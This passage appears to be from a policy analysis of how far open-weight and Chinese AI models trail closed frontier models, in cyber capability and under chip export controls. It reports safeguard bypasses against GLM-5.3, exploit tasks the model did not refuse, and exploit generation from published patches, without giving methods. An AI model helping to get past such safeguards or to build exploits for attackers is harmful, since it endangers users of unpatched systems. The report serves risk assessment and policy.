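In a comparison published in July 2026, AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest eight suit experts with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched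 Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran longer exercises in simulated computer networks. The main one has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The results do not show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan.

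V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this exercise. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months old and had not led in cyber even at release, so V4 Pro's lag was at least seven months and possibly much longer. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. That range is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

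CAISI finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It used ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, and its own CTF-Archive security puzzles. It added older results from two earlier benchmarks and applied item response theory to the cyber results alone. GLM-5.2 came out level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 131 days before it, a lag of a little over four months. The strongest closed models were well ahead. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CTF-Archive, Mythos Preview 66% and GLM-5.2 39%.

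Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a cyber version of the company's index that combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test exploit development, and only one is explicitly about defence. The index includes AISI's tasks and exercises, so it is not fully independent of AISI's estimate. It also corrects for impossible questions. One benchmark contains 898 flaws, but its makers think only 60 to 70% of them allow the result the test demands. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a model that succeeds on 39% of the flaws gets credit for 60%.

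In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported where the best open-weight model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, stood on this index.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long network exercises | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
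| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Exploits and puzzles | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | About 15 benchmarks | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and CAISI agree where their tests are most similar. The longer exercises account for the gap between AISI's two figures, but AISI has few such exercises and treats the result as weaker evidence.

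Epoch AI's figure is harder to compare because it covers a different model, GLM-5.3, and because of the jump in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. Six to seven months before either date is roughly early February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. If GLM-5.3 is better than those models but not as good as Mythos Preview, the lag is 6.7 months counting from the last closed models it had passed, but 4.7 months under the simple formula, which counts from Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI counted back from October instead, GLM-5.3 would be level with the closed models of March or April, and so perhaps with Mythos Preview itself.

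The table therefore can't show that the cyber lag grew between July and October. Showing that would require giving GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the same tests and applying the same matching rule to both.

### Whether GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview

Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of the capability Anthropic had warned about. They have a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free competitor, but Lambert, who favours open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

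Z.ai's own scores are less persuasive than they look. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Epoch AI had concluded in June that CyberGym was essentially saturated. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, which separates strong models better.

Results on longer attacks also suggest that a gap remains. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but closed models still led. Epoch AI lists an average success rate of 29% for Mythos Preview on a benchmark that Irregular built from similar tasks. GLM-5.3's average on its 13 scenarios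 can't exceed 23%, the share it completed at least once, so it trails Mythos Preview if the benchmark uses the same scenarios.

How far open models trail closed ones also depends on how much computing the user pays for. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks to measure how long a task models can handle. Open models trailed by 5.7 months. Task length was also doubling every 5.7 months, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

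But when the researchers gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the measured rate, which is more than the whole lag of open-weight models. Open-weight models may gain less from extra tokens, but they are often cheap enough to make the attempt worthwhile. AISI estimated that one long exercise cost $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro.

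### The lag as time to patch

The lag gives defenders the preparation time AISI describes only if they find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before open-weight models catch up. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, they had a little under five months.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May.

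Defenders may not have needed Mythos Preview for this. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked internet program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them. "Cyber capability" averages these two skills, among others, so attackers with open-weight models may be much less than five months behind at finding flaws.

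After finding flaws, defenders also have to fix them and get the fixes installed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced working exploits from security fixes that a developer had published but not yet delivered to users. Publishing a fix can therefore put people at risk until they receive it. The lag between open and closed models gives defenders enough time only if it covers the slowest step, which is often installation. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, one critic of open releases points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

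Defenders outside Glasswing had less time. Anthropic's first Mythos-class model available to them, Fable 5, came out on 9 June, 80 days before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. GPT-5.5 had been available since April, but Epoch AI rates it well below Mythos Preview at developing exploits.

It is still unclear how much the head start mattered. A little over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, and people began to call it "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

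Neither the quiet September nor the wave of disclosures and attacks is good evidence of how dangerous GLM-5.3's capabilities are. Many disclosures are the work of defenders, and nobody has established how much GLM-5.3 contributed to the attacks. More importantly, GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months fixing flaws, so a quiet September can't show what would have happened if attackers had had the same capability in April, before any of that work was done.

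### What restricting a closed model gains

People who oppose restrictions often argue that if open-weight models lag by only a few months, keeping a closed model from the public delays access to equal capabilities by only that long. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) makes a version of this argument. It adds that attackers avoid closed models because the developers watch for abuse, and that they can retrain open-weight models to be even more useful to them. On this view, restricting closed models mainly takes good tools away from defenders.

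The claim is right as an upper limit. If a restriction starts on date T, and R is the first date on which any unrestricted model is as good, then

time gained ≤ R − T

R can come before the open-weight lag has passed, because people with access to a rival's closed model can use that just as well. When a government restricts a single company, that company's lead over its competitors may matter more than the open-weight lag.

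R is not fixed, though. Open-weight developers may learn from closed models by distillation, so withholding a closed model can delay the open-weight copy. The latest lag is also a poor forecast after a jump in capability, as AISI warned in July. Saxe's argument also depends on the months being worth little, which the lag can't establish. Five months could be very valuable if defenders have a tool that attackers lack, but would achieve much less if nobody has it.

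This is a good reason to prefer Glasswing's approach to a general ban. Saxe himself proposes wide access to closed models, with monitoring and quick action against abuse. That would help many more defenders than Glasswing did, but it relies on developers noticing attackers in time. Safeguards can also hinder defence. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests.

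### Testing or delaying open releases

A third use of the lag is to decide when to examine open-weight models most carefully. If closed models gained a dangerous ability in April and the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model with that ability is likely between August and November. Governments and developers can use this estimate to test strong models before publication, while they can still change the release decision. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers choose how openly to release each model based on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

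In July, the British and American institutes tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July, and the weights were due by 27 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. It never gained full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In the 32-step exercise, it reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

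However, K3 completed the whole exercise in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Twelve attempts give the open-weight model a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as one attempt by the best closed model, which succeeded in seven of ten. The exercise has no defenders, while those on a real network might notice the failed attempts. Even so, a lag in average performance can hide an ability that open-weight models already have some of the time.

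The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They published four days before the weights were due, which was enough time to warn people of a dangerous result but too little to prepare them for it.

Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said Z.ai was the first Chinese lab they knew of to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay sets an encouraging precedent, but two weeks is short compared with the months that patching takes.

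Z.ai also spent the delay strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards. The company described systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to refuse malicious tasks. The objection here is more serious, because none of these safeguards binds someone who runs the weights on their own computer. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open weights, also concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

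Attackers may not have to modify the model. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. Defenders also develop exploits for legitimate reasons, so a refusal rule strict enough to stop attackers would also stop many defenders.

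A test before an open release should therefore measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. If those capabilities are unacceptable, better refusals will not help, and the developer would have to withhold the weights or train the model to be worse at the dangerous tasks. Z.ai instead deliberately let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities. The cyber lag is hard to forecast because a developer can shorten it within a few months through such training.

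### What the US government did

The most forceful US action of 2026 concerned closed models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

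In the directive, Commerce treated access to a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. This went beyond the Diffusion rule of January 2025, which had controlled copies of closed weights but added no limits on using a model through an app. After the interruption, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2.

None of the three cyber estimates can have informed the directive, because AISI and CAISI published theirs in July and Epoch AI in October. The department had CAISI's May estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind, but that measured general capabilities, not cyber capabilities specifically. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, four days after the directive. The restriction still had a point, since GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits, and Mythos 5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was a closer substitute. If it was good enough for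 an attacker, the directive could have gained at most 77 days, even if Commerce had kept it in force all summer.

The government did much less about open-weight models. The Next Web reported in August that a new voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk did not yet appear to cover open ones. Open weights cannot be recalled once released, which would suggest reviewing them more closely than closed models. But the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and a voluntary American review has little influence over them.

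In July, Anthropic cited reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Such a ban would do little against cyberattacks, because criminals would ignore it, and American companies under attack would lose a tool that Hugging Face had used to defend itself. By mid-August, according to Axios, the administration still appeared to be considering how to regulate open models.

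CAISI's testing was the government's most direct use of the lag. In its July assessment, CAISI described GLM-5.2's cyber lag by naming a closed model at a similar level and giving that model's release date, rather than stating the lag in months. A release date is easier to check and does not suggest a forecast. In September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

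### Controls before publication, in Washington and Beijing

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. With the June directive, Commerce could stop Anthropic from serving Fable 5 because Anthropic ran the model, but it had no comparable power over GLM-5.2. American controls can affect a Chinese release only by restricting what the developer needs to build the model.

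China's government could restrict access to Chinese models more directly. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had summoned three developers, including Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreigners' use of their strongest models. The most drastic option was to forbid publishing them. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS describes draft Chinese export controls as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models, and considers what this would mean for countries that want AI they can run themselves.

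If Beijing did stop such releases, the open-weight lag would probably lengthen at once, because the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one on Raschka's index in December. Defenders would have more time before criminals could download the next Mythos-class model, but Chinese companies and state agencies could keep using models that nobody outside China could inspect. Officials who had relied on open-weight releases to judge Chinese progress would know less about it, and a growing lag would no longer mean that China had fallen further behind.

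## What the lag says about chip export controls

China's government can decide who gets Chinese models, while the US government influences them mainly through the chips that developers use to train and run them. Since 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and both supporters and opponents of the controls cite the lag. Supporters say Chinese models remain behind because their developers are short of chips. Opponents say a lag of only a few months shows the controls have failed, or have pushed Chinese companies to find substitutes.

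### The argument after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, gave both sides of the export-control debate new evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, although it calls this a speculative guess. R1 took about a tenth as many and roughly matched o1 on DeepSeek's tests. This could mean that chips mattered less than people had thought, or that copying a breakthrough takes much less compute than making one, since OpenAI had shown months earlier that a reasoning model was possible.

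Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, argues in detail for the controls. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told senators in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Feith also said Huawei would make only about 1 to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly complained of shortages, and Chinese buyers were going to great lengths to smuggle chips. Feith saw these as signs that the policy was "biting". On this view, Chinese models stay behind because the best models need the most computing power, which the controls keep China from getting.

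Opponents of the controls can point out that the chip shortage seems to have done little to hold China back. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). American private investment in AI was 23 times as large as China's. Rogelberg (2026) covered the same report under the headline *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. But the index measures the gap in scores rather than time, and a 2.7% gap could take one month to close or eight. Two weeks later, CAISI published its estimate that the lag was eight months.

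China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool*, a newsletter article, goes further and questions whether advanced chips were ever the binding constraint. It cites a Chinese ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops of national computing capacity, far more than Western estimates based on chip exports and satellite images, and notes that nine Chinese companies released models at or near the frontier in April 2026. If the figure is right, China may already have plenty of the computing capacity that the controls are meant to restrict. However, a national total does not show how much of that capacity one developer can use for a training run. The companies' own complaints are better evidence of this, although the companies have an interest in getting more chips.

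The argument about substitutes is that a chip shortage gives Chinese developers a reason to find methods that need less computing power, and sends Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI partly accepts the point about methods. It notes that developers short of compute may try risky ideas that a richer company would avoid, and it credits DeepSeek with several inventions. But it doubts that such developers innovate faster overall, because testing new ideas also takes a lot of compute.

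Feith rejects the second part, noting that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable US controls, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips began before the recent restrictions. This shows that China can build an industry without controls to prompt it, but controls could still affect how fast it builds one.

The lag in models doesn't show whether Huawei's chips are catching up, because a Chinese model that is only four months behind may have been trained on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Feith reports that Huawei's newest chip, on sale since about March 2026, is still worse than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, so China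 can be more than three years behind in chips even when its models are only months behind.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China during this debate. In April 2025 it blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It allowed them again in July, and in December it approved exports of the more powerful H200. The Commerce Department then set fairly strict licensing rules for the H200, and according to Feith, China had received no H200s by April 2026.

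DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 both came out in April 2026, before any legally exported H200 had arrived, so the lags that CAISI and Epoch AI reported in May do not measure the effect of H200 sales. Feith suspects that the Chinese government was partly responsible for the delay, because some officials wanted developers to rely on Huawei. If so, part of the push towards substitutes came from Beijing.

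By mid-2026, estimates of the lag included CAISI's eight months, the seven months cited by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, and DeepSeek's own three to six. Feith's argument that the export controls work is based on evidence about chips and does not depend on any of these estimates, so it is harder to refute with one impressive Chinese model.

In July 2026, the week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads. K3's lag was between one and five months, depending on the index. The argument that a short lag proves the controls useless would therefore have been much stronger on one index than on another, although the chips and the rules were the same.

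### The US–China lag and the open–closed lag

Many of the best-known estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the chip controls apply to Chinese companies whether or not they publish their weights. Epoch AI has also compared American and Chinese models. Since 2023, every model to lead its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

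That average is twice the 3.5 months that Epoch AI found in October 2025 for open-weight models over much the same period. One reason is that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, briefly closed the gap between open and closed models in 2024 while Chinese developers were still behind. The method may also matter, since the October estimate counted statistical ties as catching up. Either way, anyone who uses the open-weight figure to argue about China is probably understating the American lead.

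Four models from the summer of 2025 show how the two comparisons can give different results. The scores are from the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | Open | 25 July | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 5 August | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 7 August | 150.0 |
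| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Closed | 24 September | 145.3 |

OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April. By the simple formula, Alibaba's open-weight model was therefore a little over three months behind. Its closed model, Qwen3-Max, came out two months later with the same score on this index as the open one, so it was a little over five months behind. Qwen3-Max's score is very uncertain, however, with a range from 139.8 to 153.2.

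OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was at least six months behind, because the company's own o3-mini had already scored 141.0 in January. Export controls cannot explain this lag, since OpenAI is an American company. It chose to publish a weaker model than its best, and two days later it released GPT-5, which scored ten points higher. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B took almost the same compute to train, so the Chinese company did better with similar resources.

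A more recent example is Amazon Ergo, which trailed the best closed model in Raschka's December comparison by almost twice as many days as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did. The controls do not restrict Amazon, so it should have been closer to the frontier than Moonshot if a shortage of chips were the main cause of the open-weight lag.

To judge the controls, officials should compare the best Chinese models of either kind with the best American models of either kind.

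### No measured case without controls

What officials want to know is how much the controls have added to the lag:

effect of controls = lag with controls − lag without controls

Only the observed lag can be measured, not the lag there would have been without the controls. The controls began in 2022 and Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, so the index has no earlier period for comparison. If Chinese models would have been level with American ones without the controls, the controls account for the entire average lag of seven months. If Chinese models would have been five months behind anyway, the controls added two months. If Chinese developers would have been less efficient without the chip shortage, and nine months behind as a result, the controls shortened the lag by two months.

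A lag can exist without export controls. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia's chips, and its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on the ECI in May 2025. A week earlier, Alibaba had released a model that scored 139.4. The ranges for the two scores overlap, and Medium 3 may not have been the best model Mistral could make. But access to American chips had not put Mistral ahead of its Chinese competitor, so a lasting lag alone is weak evidence that a chip shortage caused it.

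The longest Chinese lag, 14 months, has a similar problem. DeepSeek-V2 took about that long to match GPT-4, but American companies with plenty of chips also needed about a year to surpass GPT-4.

The controls also changed after 2022. The Diffusion rule of January 2025 absorbed the existing limits on sales to Chinese companies abroad. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May, it apparently opened a loophole. Feith explains that Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell line, for use in China, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could buy servers full of them. BIS did not state that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026. CAISI measured a lag of eight months and Epoch AI one of four months, both while this loophole was open, so neither estimate shows what a fully enforced control would do.

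### How a tenfold shortage becomes a lag of months

Epoch AI asked in April 2026 how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay so close to them. One explanation it considered was that these companies invent better methods, but the leaders also have excellent researchers and can run more experiments. Another was that they copy the leaders' methods. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less compute. But a new training run might take three months, during which the leaders continue to improve, and the leaders can also copy the methods that Chinese companies publish.

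Epoch AI found the third explanation, distillation, the most convincing. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

The amount of compute that distillation saves varies widely between tests. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, matching the results by ordinary training would have taken several times more compute on GPQA Diamond and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. The savings across many abilities are probably much smaller. Olmo 3, an open model trained with distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold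 compute gap several-fold but does not close it.

A simple model shows what this does to the lag. Suppose that capability depends only on compute, that every developer's compute grows fourfold a year, and that the leader has G times as much as the follower. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lag in months = 12 × log G / log 4

Copying reduces G, because the follower needs less compute to reach the same level.

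| Saving from copying | Gap that remains | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 20 months |
| 2.5 times | 4 times | 12 months |
| 5 times | 2 times | 6 months |

The growth rate and the savings are invented, so the last row's similarity to measured lags is no evidence that the model is right. But the model shows how a country could have a severe shortage of chips and still be only six months behind. It also shows that the lag could grow from six months to 20 if American companies stopped distillation completely and the supply of chips stayed the same.

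The model also implies that the lag stays the same only if the followers' effective compute grows as fast as the leaders'. If the controls had frozen Chinese developers' compute, and copying saved no more than before, the lag would have grown by a month every month. Epoch AI similarly guesses that the gap in capabilities has not changed much because the overall compute gap has not. A steady lag is therefore compatible with controls that keep China at a disadvantage, but not with controls that have stopped its progress.

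### Smuggled and rented chips

Some of the compute behind Chinese models comes from chips that the controls were supposed to keep out of China. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate is about 660,000, or a third of China's total compute.

Without that third, China would have had to multiply its remaining compute by 1.5 to make up the loss. In the simple model above, smuggling therefore shortened the lag by 12 × log 1.5 / log 4, or about three and a half months. If China's other chips amount to about 1.3 million H100s, as the median implies, the low estimate of smuggled chips gives just under two months and the high one about seven. These figures assume that smuggled chips were spread evenly among all users. If the leading developers had more than their share, smuggling shortened the lag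 by more.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. They can keep using chips they bought before a control took effect. American companies have helped them too by publishing model weights and methods, as Meta did with Llama.

This weakens the claim that a short lag proves chips don't matter, because Chinese developers would hardly pay smugglers and foreign data centres if they could do as well without the chips. But the evasion also counts against the policy, since a control that buyers can get around costs American companies sales and gains less time than its supporters expect. The two sides may agree about the lag and disagree about whether the government can enforce its rules well enough to change it.

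Feith wanted Congress to deal with these routes separately. The proposals included a bill on rented compute, a bill requiring chipmakers to build in measures against smuggling, and a bill to identify foreign companies that distil American models. If all three became law and the lag then grew, it would be hard to tell which bill had widened it.

### Why equal months can mean unequal gaps

The same lag means more when AI is improving faster. Suppose that the length of task AI can finish doubles every d months, and that Chinese models are L months behind. The best American models can then finish tasks that are longer by a factor of

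2^(L/d)

In November 2026, METR found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares that with a slower rate of one doubling every 7 months.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |

If the best American model can finish a ten-hour task, a Chinese model four months behind can finish one of about 6.7 hours at the slower rate of progress, but only 4.6 hours at the faster rate, when task length doubles every 3.6 months. At the slower rate, the American model's task is about 1.5 times as long as the Chinese model's. To keep that ratio at the faster rate, the Chinese developer would have to cut its lag from four months to about two.

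Opponents who cite an unchanged four-month lag as proof that the controls have no effect could therefore miss a growing difference in what the models can do. But that growth is not evidence that the controls work, because it follows from faster progress and would happen even if Chinese developers' share of the world's chips had not changed. A task that takes twice as long is also not necessarily twice as valuable. METR's tasks are largely software, so the ratios may be different for other work.

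Faster progress could eventually lengthen the lag in months as well. Epoch AI pointed out that the leading companies can run more of the best models to speed up their own research. It expected this to matter more within a few years, and thought it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### Building a model and serving it

The lag compares how good each side's best model is, not how many people can use it. A developer can copy a trained model's weights for almost nothing, but every answer the model generates takes computing time. If two countries have equally good models, the lag is zero, but a country with ten times as many chips can serve about ten times as many users or run about ten times as many agents.

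The H20 decision was largely about this second use of chips, running models. Feith notes that the H20's extra memory bandwidth makes it useful for running AI on a large scale. Selling it could help Chinese companies serve more customers without improving their best model, at least at first. Training and running models overlap, though, because developers now train reasoning models by running them on huge numbers of problems.

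Chinese companies appear to have been short of computing capacity by late 2026. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports comments by Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, on the effect of the controls. Tencent had said that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud growth to slow for the coming year and not return to its earlier pace until 2028. Even if Alibaba published a model as good as the best American one, it might be unable to meet demand for it.

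Publishing the weights gets around part of this problem. A company in Brazil or the United States can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own Nvidia chips, so the developer doesn't have to supply them. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Williams (2026) warns that America's strategy of leading with frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. That could happen even if the lag never shrank, because many customers don't need the best model. Chip controls can limit China's cloud companies, but they do little to stop Chinese models from spreading on hardware that others own.

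### The test at the end of 2026

In November, the US government and American AI companies tightened several restrictions at almost the same time. The new BIS rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, and OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes these changes as a clampdown on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

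According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to the safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing.

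Less frequent releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot leads the Chinese developers, is three months behind the frontier on each release day and publishes nothing in between. With a release every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. With a release every 12 months, it grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. Other Chinese developers or smaller updates could fill the gap, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

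Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a similar figure and warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be within the range since 2023, when the US–China lag on Epoch AI's index has varied from 4 to 14 months. The cause of a rise to nine months would also be hard to establish. Supporters of chip controls would credit the controls, but safeguards against distillation may be partly responsible, because GLM-5.5 was already late when the chip rule took effect.

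Chinese developers have also kept adapting. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, GLM-5.4 will be a good example of a developer saving compute when it is scarce, though Z.ai would have had reason to save money even without a shortage.

On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the controls. In his opening statement, the chairman, Tim Scott, discussed smuggling and remote access but gave no figure for the lag (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work.

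*What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, which Nvidia had long denied. He also maintained that the company had followed the rules. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia had developed software to help locate its chips.

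Huang's admission supports the view that Chinese developers kept their lags short by using more American chips than the law allowed, but it doesn't show how many more or who received them. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If it did send chips to China before then, Chinese developers could have used them to train the models that narrowed the gap in late 2025 and 2026.
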